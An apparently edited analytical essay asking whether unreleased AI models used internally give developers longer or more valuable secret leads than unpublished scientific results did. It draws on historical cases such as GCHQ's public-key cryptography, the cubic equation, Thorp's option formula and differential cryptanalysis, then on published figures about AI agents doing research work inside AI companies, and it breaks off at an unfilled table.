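# Unreleased AI models and unpublished theories: how private use changes what a secret lead is worth

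## Secret leads, and the argument that AI models are different from theories

A person or organisation has a private lead when they have a result or technology that rivals lack and cannot see. People estimating how long an AI company could keep such a lead often turn to the history of science, where discoverers who kept a result secret usually lost their lead when someone else found it independently. By that record, private leads are short. One objection is that a scientist can do almost nothing with an unpublished theory, while a company can use an unreleased AI model as soon as training ends, including to help build the next one.

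### Why scientists publish

Scientists' main reward for a discovery is credit, which goes to whoever makes it public first. A chemist who solves a problem in March but doesn't publish the solution has no claim against a rival who publishes it in April. In the seventeenth century Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's new journal in London, used this incentive to persuade natural philosophers to give up their long habit of secrecy. In return for disclosing their findings, they got a public record in the journal that the findings were theirs.

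Scientists who publish second pay a smaller penalty than is commonly believed. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their models in a shared database before they publish. Hill and Stein used the deposits to find pairs of teams that had independently done the same work. The team that published second was less likely to reach a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations.

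The same reward system also produces temporary secrecy. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that scientists hide their work in its early stages for fear that someone will forestall them, then rush out premature papers to stake a claim. So the typical scientific secret lasts from the first promising result to the finished manuscript, and the scientist wants to publish. Hoarding, which means using one's own discoveries while keeping them from rivals, is different and much rarer in science, so evidence from science may not apply to companies that might hoard.

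### Multiple discovery

In a multiple discovery, two or more people or groups find the same result independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it.

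Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, built a theory from the list. He argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In his account, a great scientist makes discoveries that would otherwise take many lesser scientists, but those scientists would still make them eventually. In 1961 Merton even proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, quotes this line alongside the case of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's results were unknown to other scientists, who later made the same discoveries independently.

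If others usually find the same thing soon afterward, a secret lead does not last long.

The inference holds only if rediscovery is both common and quick, and a list of famous coincidences doesn't show that it is either. Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?*, a research review, and then looks for actual rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but the chance of this happening on any single project works out to about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The share is far lower for US patent applications, at around 0.02 percent.

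These rates imply long waits. If somebody else has a constant chance p of finding a given result each year, the chance that nobody has found it after t years is (1 − p)^t. Clancy calculates that with p at 2 to 3 percent, a dropped idea has a 54 to 67 percent chance of still being undiscovered after twenty years. The Cold War offers a rough check, since Soviet and American mathematicians worked for decades in partial isolation. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had done a great deal of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years and that nobody in America had been able to help him with.

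Averages mislead here, however, because most papers are minor and few people are looking for what is in them. Many more people pursue important results. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, explain the pattern with a model in which projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most scientists and so become the most competitive. Clancy illustrates the effect by raising p to 10 percent a year, which lowers the chance of twenty years without a rediscovery to 12 percent. Results stay hidden longest when nobody could see their importance beforehand.

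A more capable AI model is one of the most visible prizes in research, so the higher rates are the relevant ones. Even at 10 percent a year (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), the chance of rediscovery reaches 50 percent only after about six and a half years, which is a long lead in the AI industry. For leads to last only months, competition would have to be much more intense than this, or the secret would have to get out some other way. However, the measured rates may understate the risk to a secret, because rivals normally stop searching once they read a published result but keep looking if it stays secret.

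Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim on a much larger scale than Merton could, using data on more than 40 million journal articles. They identified 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the most cited work in their own reference lists, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. Breakthroughs did come in multiples, but very unevenly, with a few sharing their predecessor with a large number of other papers. Merton's mathematical model, which treats rediscoveries as chance events scattered around an average, does not fit that pattern.

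However, the study uses a loose standard for a multiple. It pairs Watson and Crick's double helix with the work of Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, although Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's X-ray data. The study is good evidence that a field will get past a given point one way or another, but weaker evidence that a rival will soon have the same result without help.

Merton also warned that a discovery may be "anything but inevitable" if the number of competent people working on the problem falls far enough. Nobody can say how many are needed to make a solution likely within a given time, because historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others tried and failed. The warning matters for AI because only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models. Whether they count as a few investigators or as many thousands depends on how much their staff know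 of one another's work.

### How a model differs from a paper

Anyone who reads and understands a written theory has all of it. A trained AI model has two parts that people can obtain separately, the weights and the recipe. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The recipe is the knowledge of which methods, data and settings to use to train such a model. Someone who steals the weights gets a working model but may learn little about how to make a better one. Engineers can remember much of the recipe, so one who moves to a competitor brings part of it, but not the model.

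Release means letting people outside the developer use the model. A company can publish the weights, or sell access to a model that stays on machines it controls. Selling access earns the company money and reputation while keeping the weights and most details of how the model was made secret, an option Oldenburg's contributors never had. A rival can still gain some of that knowledge by training its own model on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation.

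Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, before or without any release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used inside their developers first, and some never to be released. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers would get. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* urges developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, because testing just before release is too late to prevent accidents or misuse inside the company.

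A lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the two are easy to confuse. A time lead is how long a rival would need to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much more the leader can do than the rival at a given moment. Suppose a rival's best model trails by 30 points on some scale of ability, and the rival gains 10 points a month. The capability lead is 30 points and the time lead is three months. If the rival instead trails by 60 points and gains 20 a month, the capability lead is twice as large, but the time lead is still three months.

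### The argument

With these terms the objection can be set out in four premises.

1. An unpublished theory gives its holder little power while it stays secret.
2. A developer can use an unreleased model in private, including for AI research.
3. Such use enlarges the developer's lead.
4. The historical record of short private leads comes mostly from unpublished theories and similar results.

Conclusion: the record is a poor guide to private leads in AI.

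A forecaster's starting estimate for a new case is the base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. The objection to the base rate here is that the past cases are not comparable to the new one.

Stix and colleagues come close to asserting premises 2 and 3, although they do not discuss unpublished theories. They argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and that a company that automates this labour gets further ahead, which helps it automate more. They call this a "winner takes all" dynamic and add that companies may release less to gain a competitive advantage. They made this forecast in April 2025 and acknowledged that outsiders then knew little about internal deployment.

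Premise 1 is about what people managed to do with results they kept secret. Cavendish fits it well, but a government that secretly learns to break an enemy's cipher does not, because it can read the enemy's messages for as long as the secret holds. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how many valuable theories are like the method for breaking the cipher, and on what else their holders needed before they could act.

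There is now evidence for premise 2 from inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined models while they were still secret and in use only within the companies that made them (Wiblin, *Landmark new METR report*). AI agents did significant engineering work at these companies, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). It is still unclear how far that work extends to the research decisions behind the next model.

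Premise 3 depends mainly on how a company compares with its rivals. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are relevant, but a company can work much faster than it did last year and still gain no ground on competitors that have sped up just as much. Assessing the premise also requires knowing who has the better in-house model, what else limits progress, and how quickly an advantage in one generation of models helps in developing the next.

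Premise 4 may be the most vulnerable of the four. Science is only one source of private leads. Manufacturers have profited from secret processes, and governments have built and used secret weapons, while keeping them from rivals. Economists have also estimated how fast industrial secrets leak. If those leads were also short, then a better record than the scientific one supports the same conclusion, and the objection is much weaker even if the other three premises hold.

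### Longer leads, or more valuable ones

The conclusion can mean that private AI leads last longer than the record suggests, or that they are worth more while they last. People confuse these two claims, which need different support.

The claim about value needs only premises 1 and 2. Suppose a mathematician with an unpublished theorem and a company with an unreleased model each have a six-month lead. The mathematician has only a manuscript during that time, while the company can run as many copies of the model as its computers allow, on whatever work the model does well. The company gets more out of the six months even if using the model doesn't lengthen its lead.

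The claim about duration also needs a strong form of premise 3, in which private use lengthens the time lead faster than rediscovery, departing staff, leaks and theft shorten it. A larger capability lead is not enough, as the example with the points shows. A model's usefulness does not make its recipe harder for others to find. If anything, it makes others search harder, because the most valuable discoveries attract the most competitors, and a company that visibly profits from something it has not released gives its rivals a reason to work out what it is.

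## How much power an unpublished result gives the person who holds it

Premise 1 is plausible for most of science. An unpublished manuscript earns its author no credit. Theories also improve when other people check, correct and build on them, which can't happen while a theory is secret. If the theory has a practical use, its holder has to apply it alone.

James Ellis was a cryptographer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In his memoir *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which GCHQ released in December 1997, he observed that most scientists want to publish first because "it is through dissemination that the work realises its value". He thought cryptography was different because a result is worth most when potential adversaries know least about it. He added that professional cryptographers work in closed communities, which keep outsiders out but give each member enough colleagues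 to ensure quality. An organisation can therefore do some of the checking that a lone discoverer gets only by publishing.

If Ellis was right, premise 1 is false for cryptography at least, though his own major discovery is one of the better examples supporting it.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody usually had to carry from one to the other. Armed forces used vast numbers of keys. According to Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, the British military asked Ellis in 1969 to look for ways to manage key distribution, at a time when even a 10 percent cut in the cost would have saved a significant part of its security budget.

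Everyone, including Ellis, assumed that secure communication needed a shared secret. He changed his mind when he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme for private phone calls. The recipient adds noise to the line, which drowns out the speaker for anyone listening in, and then subtracts the same noise at his own end. The speaker needs no key, because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

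Ellis worked out a version for written messages in a January 1970 report. It uses three lookup tables, and an eavesdropper may have copies of them all. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z and k in the third table, which gives p. The eavesdropper has seen x and z but not k, and could find k or p only by searching the tables, which are too large to search. They are also too large to build, so Ellis had proved only that such a system could exist.

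GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a practical version for more than three years. Then Clifford Cocks, a number theorist, joined from Cambridge in September 1973. He heard about the problem from a colleague and, by his own account, solved it in no more than half an hour. His method relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. His paper is dated 20 November 1973. His friend Malcolm Williamson tried to prove that the whole idea was mistaken, failed, and found a different method, which he wrote up in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974).

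Williamson later thought of a simpler method. Two people agree openly on a number x and a modulus q, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by q. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, so both get xᵃᵇ and can use it as a key. An eavesdropper who has seen xᵃ and xᵇ has no known quick way to compute xᵃᵇ. Williamson did not write this up until 10 August 1976.

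By then outsiders were close behind. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, but they had no way to make it work. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), recounts that in a classified paper that July, Ellis judged that the two had little idea how to find one. They found one about a month later and published it in November. It matched Williamson's second, simpler scheme in all but one detail. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed in April 1977 with the method now called RSA, of which Cocks's is a special case. GCHQ had therefore led by almost six and a half years on the concept, by less than three and a half years on Cocks's method, and by three months on Williamson's second scheme, counting from his written version.

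GCHQ seems to have got nothing out of the lead while it lasted. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that the agency seriously considered how to implement his idea and concluded, correctly in his view, that it was too expensive. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, also blamed the cost of processing. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He thought that special hardware could go much faster and that the technology for it already existed, but he had come to doubt the theory itself because he had no proof that the method was unbreakable. He admitted that ordinary ciphers lacked such a proof too, but their users had long experience of attempts to break them, while very few people were in a position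 to attack his method.

The evidence on use is incomplete. Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his memoir, so there may have been a classified one later. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, names the first military device to use public-key cryptography as the STU-III, which dates from the 1980s, long after the academic work was public.

Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, argues that GCHQ never understood what it had, which is a harsher explanation than cost. He says soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, so the agency did not see the method as a solution to the problem of managing keys. He is wrong about the keys. Ellis started from that problem, and *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, his report of January 1970, already called remote key setting a "very profitable use" for such a system.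 Schneier is more convincing when he says that the British did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He is also right that public-key cryptography is most valuable to people with no earlier arrangement, such as a shop and a new customer. Those people can use it only if both sides have it.

So even in cryptography, some results get most of their value from dissemination. Ellis's contrast applies well to a method of reading other people's messages, but less well to an encryption method that everyone would like to use.

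By keeping the work secret, GCHQ also gave up the credit and any income from patents. Singh reports that Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers overruled him. Twenty years later RSA Data Security, the company that sold RSA products, was sold for $200 million. People outside GCHQ did much more with the invention than GCHQ did. In Singh's account, Ellis acknowledged this when Diffie visited him in September 1982 and asked about the invention, saying "you people did much more with it than we did". According to Ellis's classified memo on the meeting, which Bomgardner quotes, he deflected the question instead.

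### The cubic equation

Other holders of secrets did use them, with mixed results. In sixteenth-century Italy, reckoning masters competed in contests by setting each other lists of problems, and a method that nobody else knew gave its holder a clear advantage.

Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer at the University of Bologna, found how to solve cubic equations with no squared term. *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* (Katscher, 2011) cites two reports, one dating the discovery to 1505 and the other to 1515. Del Ferro never published it, but his pupil Antonio Maria Fior knew the solution for one type, x³ + px = q. Mathematicians of the time did not use negative numbers, so they treated x³ = px + q as a separate problem, which Fior could not solve. De Angelis, a mathematician who wrote a history of the episode, thinks that Fior, who was poor, probably saw the formula as a way to get a job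 or become famous.

Del Ferro died in 1526. Early in 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher in Venice, to a contest with thirty problems a side and a limit of forty or fifty days. All thirty of Fior's problems were of the one type he could solve.

The plan failed because Fior boasted that he had the solution. A well-known treatise had declared that no general rule for such problems was possible, and Fior was counting on Tartaglia to believe it. But according to MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive, the boast drove Tartaglia to look for the rule. Tartaglia found it on 12 February 1535, eight days before the deadline, and solved x³ = px + q the next day. He later claimed to have finished all of Fior's problems in two hours. Fior could not solve Tartaglia's. Del Ferro's secret had lasted for twenty or thirty years, but Fior lost his advantage about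 six weeks after its first known use against a rival.

Tartaglia then kept the rule to himself, and he understood the danger better than Fior had. According to his account, reproduced in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a bookseller visited him in January 1539 to get the rule for Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan. Tartaglia refused to give him even Fior's questions with their answers, because he thought Cardano would work out the rule from a single solved case. That March he gave in and told Cardano the rule, after Cardano swore on the Gospel never to publish it.

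Cardano kept his oath for six years. De Angelis recounts that in 1543 Cardano and his student Lodovico Ferrari went to Bologna, where del Ferro's son-in-law showed them a notebook containing the older solution. In 1545 Cardano published the *Ars Magna*, in which he credited both discoverers. According to the Mathematical Association of America, the book has solutions to all thirteen types of cubic equation. By then Ferrari had also solved equations of the fourth degree.

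This half of the story favours premise 1. Two able people who learned the rule in 1539 got much further with it in six years than del Ferro and his pupil Fior had in twenty or thirty. Tartaglia had a victory over Fior to show for discovering the rule himself.

### Thorp's option formula

Edward Thorp did far better. He was a mathematics professor who had worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack by keeping track of the cards, and he published the method because he felt an academic ought to. When he made his next discovery, he had investors and felt he owed it to them to keep it secret.

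An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. A trader who can calculate what options are worth can buy underpriced ones and sell overpriced ones, and take an opposite position in the shares to cancel most of the risk. Thorp and Sheen Kassouf explained this kind of hedging in a 1967 book. That year Thorp also wrote down a formula for the price of an option, but he did not publish it. In *Putting the Cards on the Table*, an interview with Towle, Baker, Gerber and colleagues (2011), he said that he began to invest with the formula for people around his university and opened a hedge fund with a partner in 1969. Only he and a few employees knew the formula.

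Physics World's *Financial weaponry* dates Thorp's first investments with the formula to 1969, but in the interview he says he made them before he met the investor Warren Buffett in 1968. The 1967 claim rests mainly on his own recollection, which Physics World treats as probably right.

Thorp's lead ended in 1973, when Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula now named after them. Black had sent Thorp an advance copy, with a letter saying they had taken the hedging idea in Thorp's book one step further. Thorp's published work had helped others find the formula he had kept secret. He had three versions of it, two of them for the years when traders could not use the money they received from selling shares or options short. He sent all three to a conference almost at once because he no longer had a secret to protect.

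Thorp had been ahead for about six years, and he described the next decade as a race between his small research group and the academic world. In 1974 he took about an hour to program a solution for the "American put", an option to sell that its owner can exercise at any time. Soon afterwards he brought the results to dinner with Black to show him. Black began to explain how hard the problem was and that nobody had solved it. Thorp realised that his fund would lose its edge almost immediately if he showed Black the answer, so he put the papers back in his briefcase and listened.

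That secret earned nothing, because the Chicago exchange where he planned to use it delayed trading in puts until about 1977, and by then academics had published solutions. A model for pricing convertible bonds, which owners can exchange for shares, did much better and stayed ahead of everyone else's until the late 1980s. Around the end of 1979, the fund also found a way to profit from the fact that shares that had recently done badly tended to outperform those that had recently done well. It put this strategy aside because convertible hedging was making about as much money, some 20 percent a year, at less risk. Gerry Bamberger at the bank Morgan Stanley discovered the same strategy in 1982. He later left the bank, answered an advertisement from Thorp's fund and ran the strategy there.

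Thorp gave up recognition. "If you don't publish, you're not going to get credit", he told the interviewers, though he doubted that economists would have accepted a paper from an outsider anyway. One fund could also make very little use of the formula compared with the rest of the world. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, notes that the market in options and similar contracts was tiny in 1970 and that contracts worth $165.6 trillion were outstanding in December 2002. The formula was only one cause of that growth, but it was central to how the market worked. Thorp could have captured only a very small share of this by keeping the formula secret. That share was still enough to run a successful fund for nineteen years, so the unpublished formula gave him a good deal more than "little power".

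### Differential cryptanalysis

The useful secret that lasted longest belonged to IBM and the NSA. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between its cash machines and central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but didn't explain its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse the algorithm when IBM submitted it, and that the agency changed it and shortened its key by more than half.

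In May 1994, Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the designers had known by 1974 about a powerful way to break ciphers. They called it the "T attack", and outsiders later named it differential cryptanalysis.

The attack uses pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, and in each round it combines bits of the message with bits of the secret key by XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Take two message bits m and m′ that meet the same key bit k. The difference between the results is

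(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

and the key has dropped out. An attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to the next step differ without knowing either of them. That next step is a set of lookup tables called S-boxes, and for a given difference going in, some differences coming out are more common than others. The attacker follows a chain of likely differences through the rounds, encrypts a huge number of message pairs and waits for one that ends as predicted. Such a pair gives clues about the key.

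IBM's team designed DES to make those chains improbable. For any difference going into an S-box, they allowed at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to produce the same difference coming out, so the attacker's guess at each S-box on the chain succeeds at most one time in four. If the chances are roughly independent, a chain through n such S-boxes works at most (1/4)ⁿ of the time, which for n = 10 is less than one in a million. The team also arranged the connections between rounds so that any chain had to pass through many S-boxes. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later applied the attack to DES and estimated that it would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

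Coppersmith acknowledged that he had a personal stake in clearing DES of suspicion. But anyone can check the S-boxes against the design rules he disclosed, and the difficulty Biham and Shamir had attacking DES fits his account.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM's team decided that explaining the design of DES would reveal an unpublished attack that worked against many other ciphers, and so weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. DES protected its users against this attack. Coppersmith's paper does not say whether the NSA also used the attack to read foreign messages. IBM faced years of suspicion, which it could not answer without disclosing the secret.

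Outsiders took until about 1990 to catch up. Bert den Boer, a Dutch cryptographer, used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher called FEAL in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES at a meeting in 1989 but didn't explain how it worked, which gave him a small private lead too. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir followed soon after. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith disclosed IBM's early knowledge shortly before the book went to the publishers.

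DES itself had helped to train these rivals. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the judgment that DES did more than anything else to galvanise the study of code-breaking, because it finally gave people an algorithm to study. IBM could benefit from its secret only by releasing a cipher shaped by that secret to everybody who might rediscover it.

### Four questions that separate the cases

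A discovery's importance is a poor guide to how much its holder gained from it. Public-key cryptography changed the world more than the other three results, yet GCHQ apparently got no use from it during its lead. The answers to four questions about how a result works in practice better explain the holder's gain.

The power an unpublished result gives its holder depends partly on whether they can use it without showing it. Thorp only had to trade. Carl Friedrich Gauss could use his unpublished method of least squares to work out where to look for the lost asteroid Ceres, and announce only the position. Charles Babbage broke a famous cipher in the nineteenth century, and Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, suspects that the British government kept this quiet so that it could read enemy messages during the Crimean War. A general theory of why planets move as they do is harder to use in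 secret, because its main use is to convince and instruct other people.

Someone who uses or boasts of a secret result can reveal first that a solution exists and then what it is. Fior's boast told Tartaglia only that a solution existed, which was enough for him to find it. From 1970, Ellis's colleagues had a similar advantage over the rest of the world because they knew that what they were looking for was possible. The published S-boxes of DES revealed part of the secret itself, and Coppersmith notes that outsiders worked out several of the design rules from them. Someone who bought an option from Thorp learned little beyond the price at which he was willing to sell.

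The power an unpublished result gives its holder depends partly on whether its use can grow beyond the holder's own labour. Del Ferro's rule could be applied only as fast as a person could do the sums, and teaching somebody else to use it meant giving away the secret. Thorp had a computer do the calculating, so he was limited by his investors' money and the supply of mispriced contracts. IBM built its knowledge into a cipher that fitted on a single chip, so every copy of the chip carried the protection.

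The hardest test is whether using the result produces more results of the same kind, and it is easy to think a result passes when it doesn't. Cardano and Ferrari had to study the rule for the cubic for it to help them find other rules. Applying it to a thousand equations would only have produced a thousand solved equations. Thorp's profits supported a group that found new formulas, so using one secret did help to pay for the next, but only as fast as a few people could think.

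| Result | Usable without showing it? | Does use reveal it? | Can use outgrow the holder's labour? | Does use produce more such results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | Within government networks, but too costly in the 1970s | Perhaps, if an enemy captured the equipment | Yes, with affordable machines | No |
| Rule for the cubic | Only in part, since contests required answers | Yes, first its existence and then the rule | No | No, people had to extend it |
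| Thorp's option formula | Yes | Very little | Yes, up to the limits of capital and the market | Indirectly, through profits spent on research |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Yes | In part, through the published design | Yes, in every copy of DES | It can break further ciphers, but analysts must find the next technique |
| Unreleased AI model | Yes | Little, though rivals may guess that it exists | Yes, up to the developer's computing power | Possibly, by working on the next model |

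The table's entry for captured equipment is an inference from Ellis's design, which was meant to keep messages secret even from an enemy who had the machines.

An unreleased AI model looks most like Thorp's formula on the first two questions. Its developer can use it for internal tasks without giving outsiders the weights or the recipe. Rivals may still notice that the company is doing things it could not do before, which would be a hint like the one Tartaglia got from Fior.

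The model has a clear advantage over all four in scale. The theories that scaled did so only after somebody had built them into a machine, while a trained model is already a working program. It also does many kinds of work, whereas Thorp's formula did one, and he needed a new idea whenever that market closed to him. GCHQ had its method years before it had computers cheap enough to run it, but an AI company has to gather an enormous amount of computing power before it can train the model. It can then use that power to run copies, if it is willing to take it away from customers or the next round of training.

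The answers differ most on the fourth question. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a model can attempt all of these. People who had the rule for the cubic still had to find the rule for fourth-degree equations themselves. But "possibly" is the right entry in the table, because a model that does the routine part of research and leaves the ideas to people is closer to Thorp's profits than to a discovery that produces the next one.

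### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false as a general statement. A secret result gave Thorp years of profit, and another gave American cryptographers a defence, and perhaps a method of attack, that nobody else published for about sixteen years. The premise does hold for results whose value depends on persuading people, being first or being used by many others, which probably includes most of science. It also holds when the holder lacks the means to use the result, as GCHQ did.

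Four well-known stories cannot show how common the exceptions are. They are also a skewed selection, because each became known only after someone revealed the secret. A trading firm whose formula still works has no reason to disclose it. Profitable secrets are therefore probably more common than the historical record suggests, which weakens the premise further.

Useful secrets did not reliably last longer. Thorp kept his option formula to himself for about six years, roughly as long as GCHQ was alone in having a concept it never used, and his lead on the American put lasted about three. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer, but few people outside government were studying ciphers in the 1970s. These cases support the claim that a private lead is worth more when its holder can use it, but they give little support to the claim that such a lead lasts longer.

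A narrower version of the premise holds: some unpublished theories are powerful, but whoever uses one still has to discover the next. Thorp still had to solve the American put himself, and IBM, knowing one attack, would still have had to search for others. The contrast between theories and AI models therefore depends mostly on the fourth question, and on how much of the work of building a new model the current one can do.

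## What an unreleased model does inside the company that built it

Premise 2 is that a developer can use an unreleased model in private, including for AI research. Private use is no longer in much doubt, since AI companies now publish figures on how heavily they use their own models. The claim about research holds for writing code, fixing faults and running experiments, but there is much less evidence that models come up with ideas that improve the next model. Most of the published figures also combine unreleased models with models that any rival can rent, which makes them weaker evidence about secret leads.

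### How one model becomes a workforce

A developer can easily copy a model's weights, so the number of copies that can work at once depends on the developer's computing power. Suppose eight chips can run one copy, which handles 50 tasks at a time. A company that sets aside 8,000 chips can then run 1,000 copies and work on 50,000 tasks at once.

On its own, a model only responds to text. Engineers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a place to run code and access to the company's files, and letting it work in a loop. For example, the agent writes a program, runs it, reads any error messages and tries again until the program works or a person steps in. Agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job.

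Building a new AI model involves a lot of work that suits agents. When researchers have an idea for a better training method, someone has to turn it into code, try it on a small model, compare the results with the old method and track down the bugs. Someone then has to monitor a large training run for days or weeks. Agents can also rewrite the company's software to get more work out of the same chips. A finished model can also help train its successor directly by writing practice problems and grading the answers.

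Google DeepMind announced a system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores every version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google had by then spent over a year using a better rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, and the rule was freeing up an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

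AlphaEvolve also made one piece of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. A Gemini model had therefore helped to speed up the training of its successors, though only slightly. Judging by the two percentages, this piece of software took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a large improvement to it could hardly change the total.

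### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents at work inside an AI company. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is 24.8 agent-hours, as eWeek explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the humans worked. The August figure adds up the time of all agents running at once, including those started by other agents, so it doesn't mean one agent did three days of research in a day.

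The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In January the median researcher had made only modest use of agents. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. That use has kept growing, but by August researchers were also asking agents far more often for technical help and to monitor training runs. Several teams at OpenAI had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments broke. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, though this measure understates any planning that agents do because a plan is much shorter than a program. OpenAI also said that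 people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

To find out whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, OpenAI had an AI classifier review past sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both shorter and longer tasks, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how that affects the result.

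OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This goal is much easier than it sounds because it allows for human direction, and people often had to step in on tasks of less than a day.

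OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what agents can and can't do. Udinmwen (2026) reports the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). By then, the heaviest users' agents were using up to $23,000 of computing a day.

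The weakness in inference code is an obstacle. Faster inference would let a company run more agents on the same chips, so it is one of the most direct ways for a model to increase the amount of work it can do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's figures mostly describe what goes into research. Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving. METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that this measure lags, because a gain becomes visible only once a finished model has it. The note added that the approach also requires separating AI's contribution from that of human researchers and extra computing power.

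METR attempted this at Anthropic's invitation. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The team received figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and employee survey results, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves. METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted from the report most of the evidence METR found most informative.

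The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
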